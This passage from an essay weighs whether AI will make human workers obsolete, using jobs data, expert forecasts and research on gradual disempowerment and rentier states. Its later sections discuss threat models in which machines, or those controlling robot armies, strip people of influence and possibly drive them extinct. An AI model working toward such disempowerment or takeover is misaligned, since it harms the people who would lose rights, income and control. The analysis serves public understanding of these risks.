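The evidence is also mixed for care, which ought to be the strongest case for human work. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let 691 participants in four studies choose between a person's sympathy and an AI's. Participants chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead was much smaller in the study that used selected human replies, some by trained crisis responders. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. All the human replies came from strangers, so the results are weak evidence about a therapist a client has known for years.

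AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, already have many users. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% had tried one, and about a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with their friends. In earlier research on the companion service Character.AI, Zhao and colleagues found that companion use was associated with lower well-being. Unhappy people may be more likely to use companions, and a product can sell even if it is bad for people. But companions mostly compete with friends or with being alone, neither of which is paid work. They threaten wages only where people would otherwise have paid a therapist, tutor or carer.

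### Whether spending will move to human work

Even a small preference for people could support many jobs if everything else became very cheap. Someone with a warehouse full of clothes and gadgets may prefer one concert ticket to a second full warehouse. Imas uses this idea to predict growth in what he calls the relational sector. He told Patel that it consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on a person being involved. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and childcare as well as the arts.

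Imas's main evidence is that people buy different things as they get richer. He cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts in spending between farming, manufacturing and services. Today the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas claims only that labour's share of income won't shrink to nothing, not that it will stay at its present level.

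Philip Trammell thinks it probably will, in the very long run. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor households today leaves out goods not yet invented. He adds that human services take up time. People who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't ride with a human driver even for free, and anyone who spends an evening with a human storyteller gives up whatever better entertainment they could have had.

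Trammell's argument is strong for performers. All of arts, entertainment and recreation makes up 1.1% of American GDP, and its wages come to less than 0.6%. The argument is weaker for care and teaching, which have grown a lot as countries became richer. But they grew while no machine could do the work, so their growth doesn't show how much people would pay for a human nurse if a machine were just as good.

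### How many people it could support

If buyers spend 20% of their income on services in which all the cost is human work, that alone supports a labour share of 20%. If half the cost goes on rent, equipment and profit, it supports 10%. In general, let *h* be the share of income spent on such services, *p* the share of their cost that is pay, *y* the average income per adult and *w* a worker's yearly pay. The labour share is *h* × *p*, and the fraction of adults who can live on this work is *h* × *p* × *y*/*w*. With *y* at $100,000, a little below the American level, and *w* at $40,000:

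| Income spent on human services | Share of cost that is pay | Labour share | Adults supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 6% |
| 1.1% | 50% | 0.55% | 1.4% |

About 60% of American adults have a job, so the jobs in the first row would nearly replace all of today's employment. The last row is roughly the number of jobs that spending on arts, entertainment and recreation supports. If AI tripled average income and pay stayed at $40,000, every figure in the final column would triple, or rise until everyone who wanted such work had it. If pay also tripled, the number of jobs wouldn't change.

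Customers' time also limits how many of these jobs there can be. Suppose every adult bought an hour of one-to-one attention a day from a tutor, masseur or carer, and each worker could provide 28 such hours a week. Each worker would serve four customers, so a quarter of adults would have these jobs. If customers spent that hour in classes of 20 instead, just over 1% of adults would. Small children and frail old people need far more than an hour a day, so care could employ many more people if families insisted on human carers and could pay for them.

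Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs, about three in ten, in his relational categories. That is too high as an estimate of jobs safe from machines, because people value much of the work in schools and hospitals for its result. If customers insisted on a person for a third of those jobs, about one American worker in ten would be safe. The true fraction could be well above or below a third, and no experiment has yet measured it for nursing or teaching.

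Tastes may also change. People who grow up with AI tutors and companions may see no reason to pay extra for a person, much as few people now want a lift operator. Chess is evidence against this, at least for sport, because many of its fans are too young to remember when people played better than machines.

The jobs that remain may be ones that few people would choose. Ozimek visited a restaurant where two men did nothing but open the front door and greet customers by name. He cites this as a sign of how much people value human service, but a country where most people open doors for a rich minority would be grim, even with full employment.

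Buyers also need an income. A barber and a tutor can pay each other, but both have to buy food and housing from whoever owns the machines and the land. Both will run out of money unless the owners spend as much on human services as they collect from such workers, or governments tax the owners and pass the money on. Ozimek therefore relies on redistribution, which he considers a political problem rather than an economic one. The owners may not want that many services, since, as Trammell notes, rich people can compete for status by owning the most valuable companies as well as by hiring the largest staff.

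## What jobs data and forecasts show

If machines were already cheaper than people at most kinds of work, and most customers didn't mind, employment would be falling. Economists now have more than three years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found hardly any effect on total employment, but a widening gap for young people in jobs that AI can partly do.

### Employment as a whole

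The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how fast the mix of occupations is changing. A standard way to measure this is to add up the size of the change in each occupation's share of workers and halve the total. Suppose 100 workers are made up of 50 clerks, 30 carers and 20 drivers, and a few years later the numbers are 45, 33 and 22. The changes add up to ten, so in effect five of the 100 workers have switched occupation.

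The lab's researchers compare how the mix of jobs has changed since ChatGPT's launch with how it changed when offices adopted computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. In an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, they reported mostly stability after 33 months. People who had lost jobs with high exposure to AI weren't staying unemployed for longer either, according to the news digest Briefly. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports similar results in June 2026. The mix was changing a little faster than after the earlier technologies arrived, but the lab still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment.

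This method works well for detecting when a country's clerks are becoming care workers. It would miss employers who keep their experienced clerks but stop hiring new ones, at least until the number of clerks had fallen noticeably.

Other researchers ask employers directly. People Matters describes a survey, revised in March 2026, of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% reported no measurable effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on labour productivity. Economists at the US Census Bureau found that only about 5% of firms using AI reported that it had changed their headcount, up or down.

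On average, the executives in the four-country survey forecast that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These figures are roughly consistent, since a firm needs about 0.6% fewer workers if each worker produces 1.4% more but the firm sells only 0.8% more. So the executives, unlike George, don't expect demand to keep up with productivity. Their employees do seem to expect this, since they predicted that AI would raise employment by 0.5%.

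American finance chiefs gave similar answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 executives, most of them surveyed in November and December 2025. The Atlanta Fed (2026), the regional central bank that helps run the survey, found little evidence that firms had cut jobs because of AI or expected to do so soon. However, companies, especially larger ones, expected to move from routine clerical work towards skilled technical work.

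The survey's most quoted figure is that AI would cut 0.4% of jobs in 2026. Applied to all of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls, that would be about 640,000 jobs. By comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. *AI, Productivity, and Work*, an August 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, still describes the near-term effect on jobs as small overall, with the larger cuts mostly at larger firms.

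All these surveys rely on executives knowing how many people they would employ if AI didn't exist. That is easy for a manager who has just closed a call centre, but much harder for one who didn't replace two people who left.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and for 87,714, or 60% more, in the first five months of 2026.

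Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) gives 6,280 for November 2025 and 54,694 for the year to that point. December added only 142. By March 2026 AI had become the leading reason for cuts, with 15,341, a quarter of that month's total, according to the running log in Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Changes in AI's ability to do people's work don't explain these swings. A few large companies can change the count a lot, depending on when they announce cuts and what reasons they give.

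An employer may cite AI as a reason for job cuts even when software has not taken over the work. Managers may only expect that it will. The company may be cutting staff to pay for data centres, which was part of Meta's reason for its cuts in May. Or it may have hired too many people and blame AI because that sounds better to shareholders than weak sales, a practice critics call "AI washing".

Counts of AI layoffs can also be wrong in the other direction. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in early 2026, bringing its total to more than 30,000 since October 2025. According to Briefly, the cuts coincided with the company's push into AI, although Amazon said it was reducing bureaucracy. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those jobs were cut because of AI.

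AI layoffs also grew while employers were announcing fewer job cuts overall. Employers announced 217,362 cuts in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest first-quarter total since 2022. AI may have replaced other causes of layoffs, or employers may have started blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already displacing people comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They followed firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted these into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to language models.

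Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. About half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

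Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, which makes it hard to blame a general slump in those occupations. Firms hired fewer beginners rather than getting rid of young staff, much as American farmers stopped raising foals but went on working the horses they had. The rate at which young workers left fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. A count of layoffs like Challenger's would miss nearly all of this drop in hiring.

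Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude. Anthropic separates uses in which Claude does a task for someone from uses in which it helps them do it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over. For each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, employment growth for ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. Uses in which Claude helped showed no such pattern for young workers and were associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. This difference fits the distinction between substitution and augmentation, and it is the study's best evidence that AI is involved in the decline.

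The study's findings are closer to the Yale tracker's than the headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A gap of 21 percentage points for these young workers therefore equals at most 1.2% of total employment (10% × 57% × 21%). Total employment still grew by about 6% in the sample and about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

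### Remote work, interest rates and education

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI is not the most plausible explanation. One alternative is interest rates, which may have made firms reluctant to hire. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Before any adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, and the adjustment only reduced the difference to 17.8 points. But their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software firms and consultancies.

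Remote work is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The economists Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and falling employment was much weaker after they accounted for remote work.

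Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result from the payroll data. The difference shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points when they used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. They also looked separately at jobs that are hard to do from home, some of which, such as bank teller, filing clerk and receptionist, have fairly high AI exposure. Young workers still did worse in the more exposed jobs. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires.

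The two teams define "junior" differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, so a 35-year-old who retrains and takes a starting job counts as junior only under the first definition. Remote work probably explains little of the gap in the ADP data, but nobody has yet worked out why the results from the other data differ.

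Accounting for education weakens the AI explanation more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 17.9 points fell to 9.1. In their other sample of firms, 19.3 points fell to 5.9, too little to distinguish from chance. The adjustment may hide part of AI's effect if AI is good at exactly what graduates learn at university. Or it may remove an effect unrelated to AI, if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

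Part of the fall since 2020 also reversed an earlier rise. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The earlier gain was gone by November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years after that.

The biggest reason for caution is that the gap is much smaller in national data. For young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell only 2.2 points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The true survey figure could be zero. ADP's clients in the sample tend to be large firms and employ more people than average in exposed occupations.

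Studies of other countries don't settle whether AI is reducing the hiring of young workers. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines among early-career workers, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. That weakens the case that AI is the cause, although a firm can put off hiring because it expects to use AI next year.

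Young people entering office jobs exposed to AI in America have clearly had a bad few years, at least at large firms. AI is probably one of the reasons, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether it caused most of their difficulties or only a small part.

### How much employment figures can test

These figures rule out fast, general displacement of workers up to mid-2026. If AI had eliminated 5% of American jobs with nothing to replace them, payrolls would be short 8 million people, which is more than any plausible error in the data. Any prediction made in 2022 that most office workers would lose their jobs by mid-2026 was wrong.

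Jobs data can't show whether systems that nobody has built yet will displace people, because a machine doesn't affect the data until it costs less than a worker. Steady employment in 2026 is evidence against predictions that it would have declined by now, but it is little evidence against predictions of mass unemployment in 2035.

The figures also lag behind the technology. The ADP data end in June 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and most of the finance chiefs answered in late 2025. After a release, firms need time to buy the system, find out what it does badly and reorganise the work around it.

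### When researchers expect machines to do everything

There is little evidence about later dates except theory and expert forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks some participants when machines, without help, will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply.

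In September 2026, AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of researchers, who had answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042, and the same chance of machines doing every occupation by 2098.

This is strange because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because participants in earlier rounds were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. AI Impacts' researchers say they don't know why the gap is so large.

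Perhaps the two questions bring different examples to mind. "Every task" may suggest short pieces of work, such as writing a program or folding a shirt, while "every occupation" may suggest whole jobs, such as those of surgeons and nursery teachers. Participants may also have let laws and customers influence their answers despite the instructions. In the 2023 round, the two groups disagreed much less about the earliest plausible date, with a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of only ten years.

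Full automation should come after machines become able to do people's jobs, because employers have to find the money, reorganise the work and satisfy regulators, and someone has to build the machines. On American farms, tractors took about forty years to replace nearly all the horses and mules. AI software spreads faster than tractors did because companies can copy it, though robots still have to be built in factories. AI Impacts did not ask in either question when this process would end, so neither date is a forecast of when people will be out of work.

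The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). It uses another definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost up to five times as much as employing a person.

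| Milestone | Physical work included | Cost compared with a person | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: every task | Yes | Lower | 2042 |
| AI Impacts: every occupation | Yes | Lower | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | No | Up to five times as high | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

AGI as the panel defines it could exist without making any accountant economically obsolete, since it might cost five times as much as an accountant. It is an easier target than AI that does every task more cheaply than people, yet the panel's experts expect it eight years later than AI Impacts' respondents expect the harder target. At least one of these groups must be far off, and perhaps both are.

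Even the 2050 date overstates the panel's confidence, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050, which implies a 40% chance overall. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, so their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates, with a median of 2047.

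The AI Impacts sample also has problems. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. Its researchers think the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. People who expect AI to transform the world may also be more likely to answer a survey about it, or less likely if they are busy developing it.

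Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The question covers both replacement and an extreme form of political obsolescence, so the answers don't show which one the researchers fear. They were more worried about nearer problems. About 70% were seriously concerned about growing inequality, compared with 43% to 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals or AI causing a catastrophe.

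### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In 2016, Hinton made a well-known forecast about AI and jobs that turned out to be wrong. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The ten years are nearly over. American hospitals are short of radiologists, and the job Hinton advised students against is one of the best paid in medicine. In 2025 US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places. The *New York Times* reported that May that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, although it used AI widely.

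Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI has become very good at finding particular things in scans, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of such tools. But a tool that finds lung nodules doesn't find everything else a radiologist looks for, talk to the surgeon or take legal responsibility. Hinton concluded that an occupation would become obsolete because AI could take over one of its tasks, as did the partner at the law firm who called junior lawyers obsolete because software could summarise leases.

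It's too early to judge Dario Amodei's May 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. Less than a year and a half has passed, and he said only that this could happen. Payroll data show no sign of the unemployment he described. Hiring of beginners has fallen, which is the direction he predicted, but so far by much less than half.

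The ADP shortfall for young workers grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, when Amodei's five years end. That would be a serious problem for young people but still less than he predicted, especially as the shortfall partly reflects growth in other jobs. This projection is unreliable because better AI could make the shortfall grow faster, or it may soon stop growing if remote work or education caused much of it.

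Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about what AI can do, underestimating how fast it would improve. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that any AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person 1.5 hours, by METR's measure. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts had also given even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. If METR's May figure doubled every year, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

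AI Impacts' respondents have kept moving their forecasts earlier too. They expected machines to be able to do every task by 2061 when asked in 2016, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. These revisions don't prove that the older forecasts were wrong, since 2042 hasn't come. But if forecasters were using all the evidence they had, they should be as likely to revise a date later as earlier, and each of these revisions made it earlier.

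Forecasters have tended to expect AI to improve more slowly than it did, while Hinton expected job losses in radiology that didn't follow. A forecaster today might reasonably predict earlier dates for new AI capabilities but allow more time before people lose their jobs. It is hard to judge from radiology how much more time to allow, because AI took over only parts of the job and doctors still do the rest. Hospitals would have much less reason to delay replacing radiologists if a system could do all of their work.

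## What follows if people are no longer needed

If machines could do all of a radiologist's work, and everyone else's, for less than a person needs to live on, people would lose their wages. The last premise of the obsolescence argument is that they would then lose their income, influence or lives, but unemployment alone doesn't cause any of these.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operators asked. David Duvenaud is one of the paper's six authors. The argument runs roughly like this:

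1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions can't run without human work and thought.
3. If machines supply the work and thought, the unintended influence disappears and the deliberate kind gets weaker.
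4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence over one institution makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues think citizens of democracies can see elections but can't see how much of their good treatment comes from governments needing taxpayers, soldiers and officials. On this view, they are like the residents of a mill town where the mill owner pays for the clinic because sick weavers can't weave. The residents petition him every year to keep it open, and they may believe that the petitions work. They would find out whether they do only when machines replaced the weavers.

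Schools show how the incentive could change. Suppose a government spends $100,000 educating a child, who then pays $150,000 more in tax over her life than she otherwise would, leaving the government $50,000 better off. If machines reduce the extra tax to $15,000, the government loses $85,000 and will keep the school open only if voters insist or the people in charge value education for other reasons.

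Soldiers matter because they can refuse orders. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud imagines someone announcing on the radio that he is the new president. Today people can call a soldier they know and ask if it's true. The plotter has to win over many soldiers, but with a robot army he would need to win over only the few people who control the software.

Duvenaud also repeats the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account that Prussia began educating commoners in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed better-educated soldiers. Duvenaud argues that if military competition led states to provide schools, it could also lead them to stop. Not all historians of schooling would accept this account. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite in support, argues that governments often built primary schools after rebellions, to teach obedience. A government with that motive might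 keep its schools open after it stopped needing workers, though its pupils might learn little that helped them.

More recent history is mildly reassuring. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and didn't take away their votes. But it still needed their taxes, so the example doesn't show what a government would do if it needed nothing from its citizens.

Being needed has also never been enough to give people influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and have no vote there. Workers gain influence when they can refuse to work, and governments and employers can stop them from refusing. Duvenaud's own claim is more modest: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He says even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. This is a convincing reason to think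 that people who are needed will be kept alive, but a much weaker reason to think they will be free.

### How one loss could lead to another

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, so companies mostly make what people want. If wages dwindled, companies would serve whoever had the money instead. A company that grew rich by replacing its staff would also have the means and the motive to lobby against laws protecting jobs, and to persuade the public that such laws were backward. Kulveit and colleagues compare such companies to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes.

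Their argument about culture is more speculative. The spread of harmful ideas has always had a limit, because a community that adopts them suffers and has fewer members left to pass them on. Ideas that machines write and spread among themselves would have no such limit. The 2026 paper *Memetic Capture* even argues that the whole process starts with culture. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, but it cites only a 2014 chapter for this, and researchers still disagree about how large such effects are.

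Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, replied to Kulveit and colleagues that people with money would remain the main buyers of culture, so its makers would have to please them. If he is right, people would lose their influence over culture only after losing their incomes. Duvenaud's example is consistent with this. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested so loudly that the company brought it back. Duvenaud concedes that this wasn't disempowerment, because people wanted the model and got it.

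In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people who see their neighbours losing work may organise, and that a society is unlikely to become powerless without serious conflict. He is right to expect a reaction, and campaigners and a few legislators have already started one. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think competition will defeat it, because a company or country that holds back will fall behind those that don't.

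Whether resistance works probably depends on when it happens. A general strike is a serious threat while companies need the strikers and the police are people who may sympathise with them. Once machines do the work and the policing, a strike achieves nothing. Duvenaud points to the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital to protest against a vaccine rule and honked their horns for weeks. If trucks were driverless, nobody would have one to protest with. He also expects governments to restrict protest more once they no longer need people to move about freely for work.

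Duvenaud described the early stages in a May 2025 *Guardian* essay, "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he wrote that people would hear of friends struggling to find new work, and that companies would freeze hiring because they expected better AI the following year. Employers have been hiring fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI, though AI may be only part of the reason. Duvenaud proposed four steps: tracking AI's influence, regulating it, helping people to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation. A government could start on the first three now, but nobody knows how to do the fourth.

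### What oil states show

Some governments already depend less than others on their people's work because they get most of their income from oil or minerals instead of taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, summarise the argument, made in a large body of research, that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, badly administered, violent and slow-growing. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that AI will have a similar effect, because governments and companies that get their revenue from machines will lose their incentive to invest in people.

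Real oil states vary far more than this suggests. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries earned similar amounts from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 per person. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use, is therefore wrong to list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

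Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what the rulers feared. An autocrat who faces a credible threat of revolt may buy support with schools and hospitals, and Oman's sultan came to power in the middle of a rebellion. Drago and Laine accept this but don't expect it to help people much against AI. A ruler can go back to repression when the threat passes, and surveillance and armed drones might remove it permanently. If so, how a ruler treated people would depend on his weapons and surveillance at least as much as on the source of his money.

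Norway shows that a country can live well on oil without its people threatening revolt. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Listhaug's *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (2005) describes how the state took a strong role in production and taxed it heavily. NUPI's *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources* reports that in the early years powerful people from the security sector seemed to be taking Norway in a corrupt direction, with some striking similarities to Russia. Open public debate and honest officials seem to have prevented this.

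Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. If AI has a similar effect, today's democracies would be safer than other countries. But oil is an incomplete test of what happens when people are no longer needed, even for democracies. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so it still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, and every oil state has needed human soldiers and officials.

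### Owning the machines

Perhaps people could give up their jobs and live on the income from the machines. If everyone owned a share of the machines, an automated economy would make everyone richer.

Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Rudolf Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* seems to contradict this by arguing that AI will entrench those who already hold power. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on which assets a person owns. Land became a smaller part of a growing economy, and something similar could happen to the wealth of a family that owns a house and a few shops. A fund that owned part of every company would avoid this problem, but when Duvenaud spoke in August 2025,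 ordinary investors couldn't buy shares directly in Anthropic or xAI.

A small difference in returns compounds. If total wealth grows by 10% a year and a household's by 8%, the household will be 47 times richer after 50 years, but its share of the total will have fallen by 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The household lives well but has less and less say in what the economy is used for.

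Ownership can protect people only if they have shares before their wages disappear, and the poorer half of the population owns very little now. They must also keep those shares, because someone who goes bankrupt in a fully automated economy couldn't start again by working, as she can today. And courts must keep enforcing the claims of owners who contribute nothing. The aristocrats are a fairly comforting precedent here, since most of them lost power gradually and kept their houses.

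### Voting for a share

Voters could also tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. In an economy that produces $100,000 per adult, paying each adult $40,000 would take 40% of output. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same payment would take 4%. A basic income gets easier to fund as machines improve, so the question is whether governments would keep paying it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. *Position* concludes that legislators should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to do so. Duvenaud adds that when nobody can earn more by working, people can get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group a larger payment, and he compares them to baby birds cheeping for the same food. Politics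 would become more bitter, which might tempt a government to stop listening to its citizens.

This protection lasts as long as elections still decide who controls the tax office, the police and the army. Countries also have to coordinate their taxes to some extent, or AI companies will move to wherever taxes are lowest. Legislators could write the payments into a constitution, which would help against a hostile majority, but a ruler with an obedient robot army could ignore it.

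### AI systems that act for their users

If people can't keep up with a fast, complicated economy, each could have an AI to read contracts, argue on their behalf and watch politicians. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, and Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope.

He has two doubts about it. The first is that even when everyone sees a disaster coming, they may fail to cooperate to prevent it, as governments did before the First World War. The second is that governments may not let citizens have an AI that is really on the citizens' side. Governments already have good reasons to forbid AI from helping people make bombs, and a government that felt threatened might also forbid it from helping them organise an effective protest. That government would then keep the unrestricted version for itself.

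The delegate could also change what its user wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, raises the possibility that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect human values. People could give up control without intending to, by repeatedly accepting suggestions because that was quicker.

A delegate therefore has to be loyal to its user, nearly as capable as the systems that companies and governments run, and transparent enough for the user to notice when it goes wrong. Even then, it may not be able to do much for a user who has no rights, money or bargaining power.

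### People who already live without working

About half of Americans, including children and pensioners, have no paid job, and most of them keep their rights and some kind of income. Drago and Laine write that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". If that were the full explanation, a rich country would have little reason to look after people who had stopped producing.

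Children and pensioners are weak evidence of how people who aren't needed would be treated, because children will work later, pensioners have worked and saved and, most importantly, can still vote, and both have relatives with jobs. People whose disabilities mean they will never work are a better test. Many rich democracies spend a great deal on their care without expecting a return, so compassion and law can clearly protect people whom the economy doesn't need.

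People who can't work are protected by others who have influence and care about them. That protection can fail, as it did when the Nazi government murdered about 250,000 people with disabilities, whom its propaganda called "useless eaters". If nobody were needed, everyone would depend on whoever controlled the machines, or on the machines themselves, to care about them in the same way.

### From lost influence to extinction

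People could lose all their influence and still live comfortably for centuries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats disempowerment and extinction as separate outcomes. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

For people to die out, the machine economy would first have to grow until it competed with them for land or energy. People would then have to lose that competition, because they couldn't outbid the machines or because the law stopped protecting their property. This would have to happen everywhere, with nobody both able and willing to keep some people alive.

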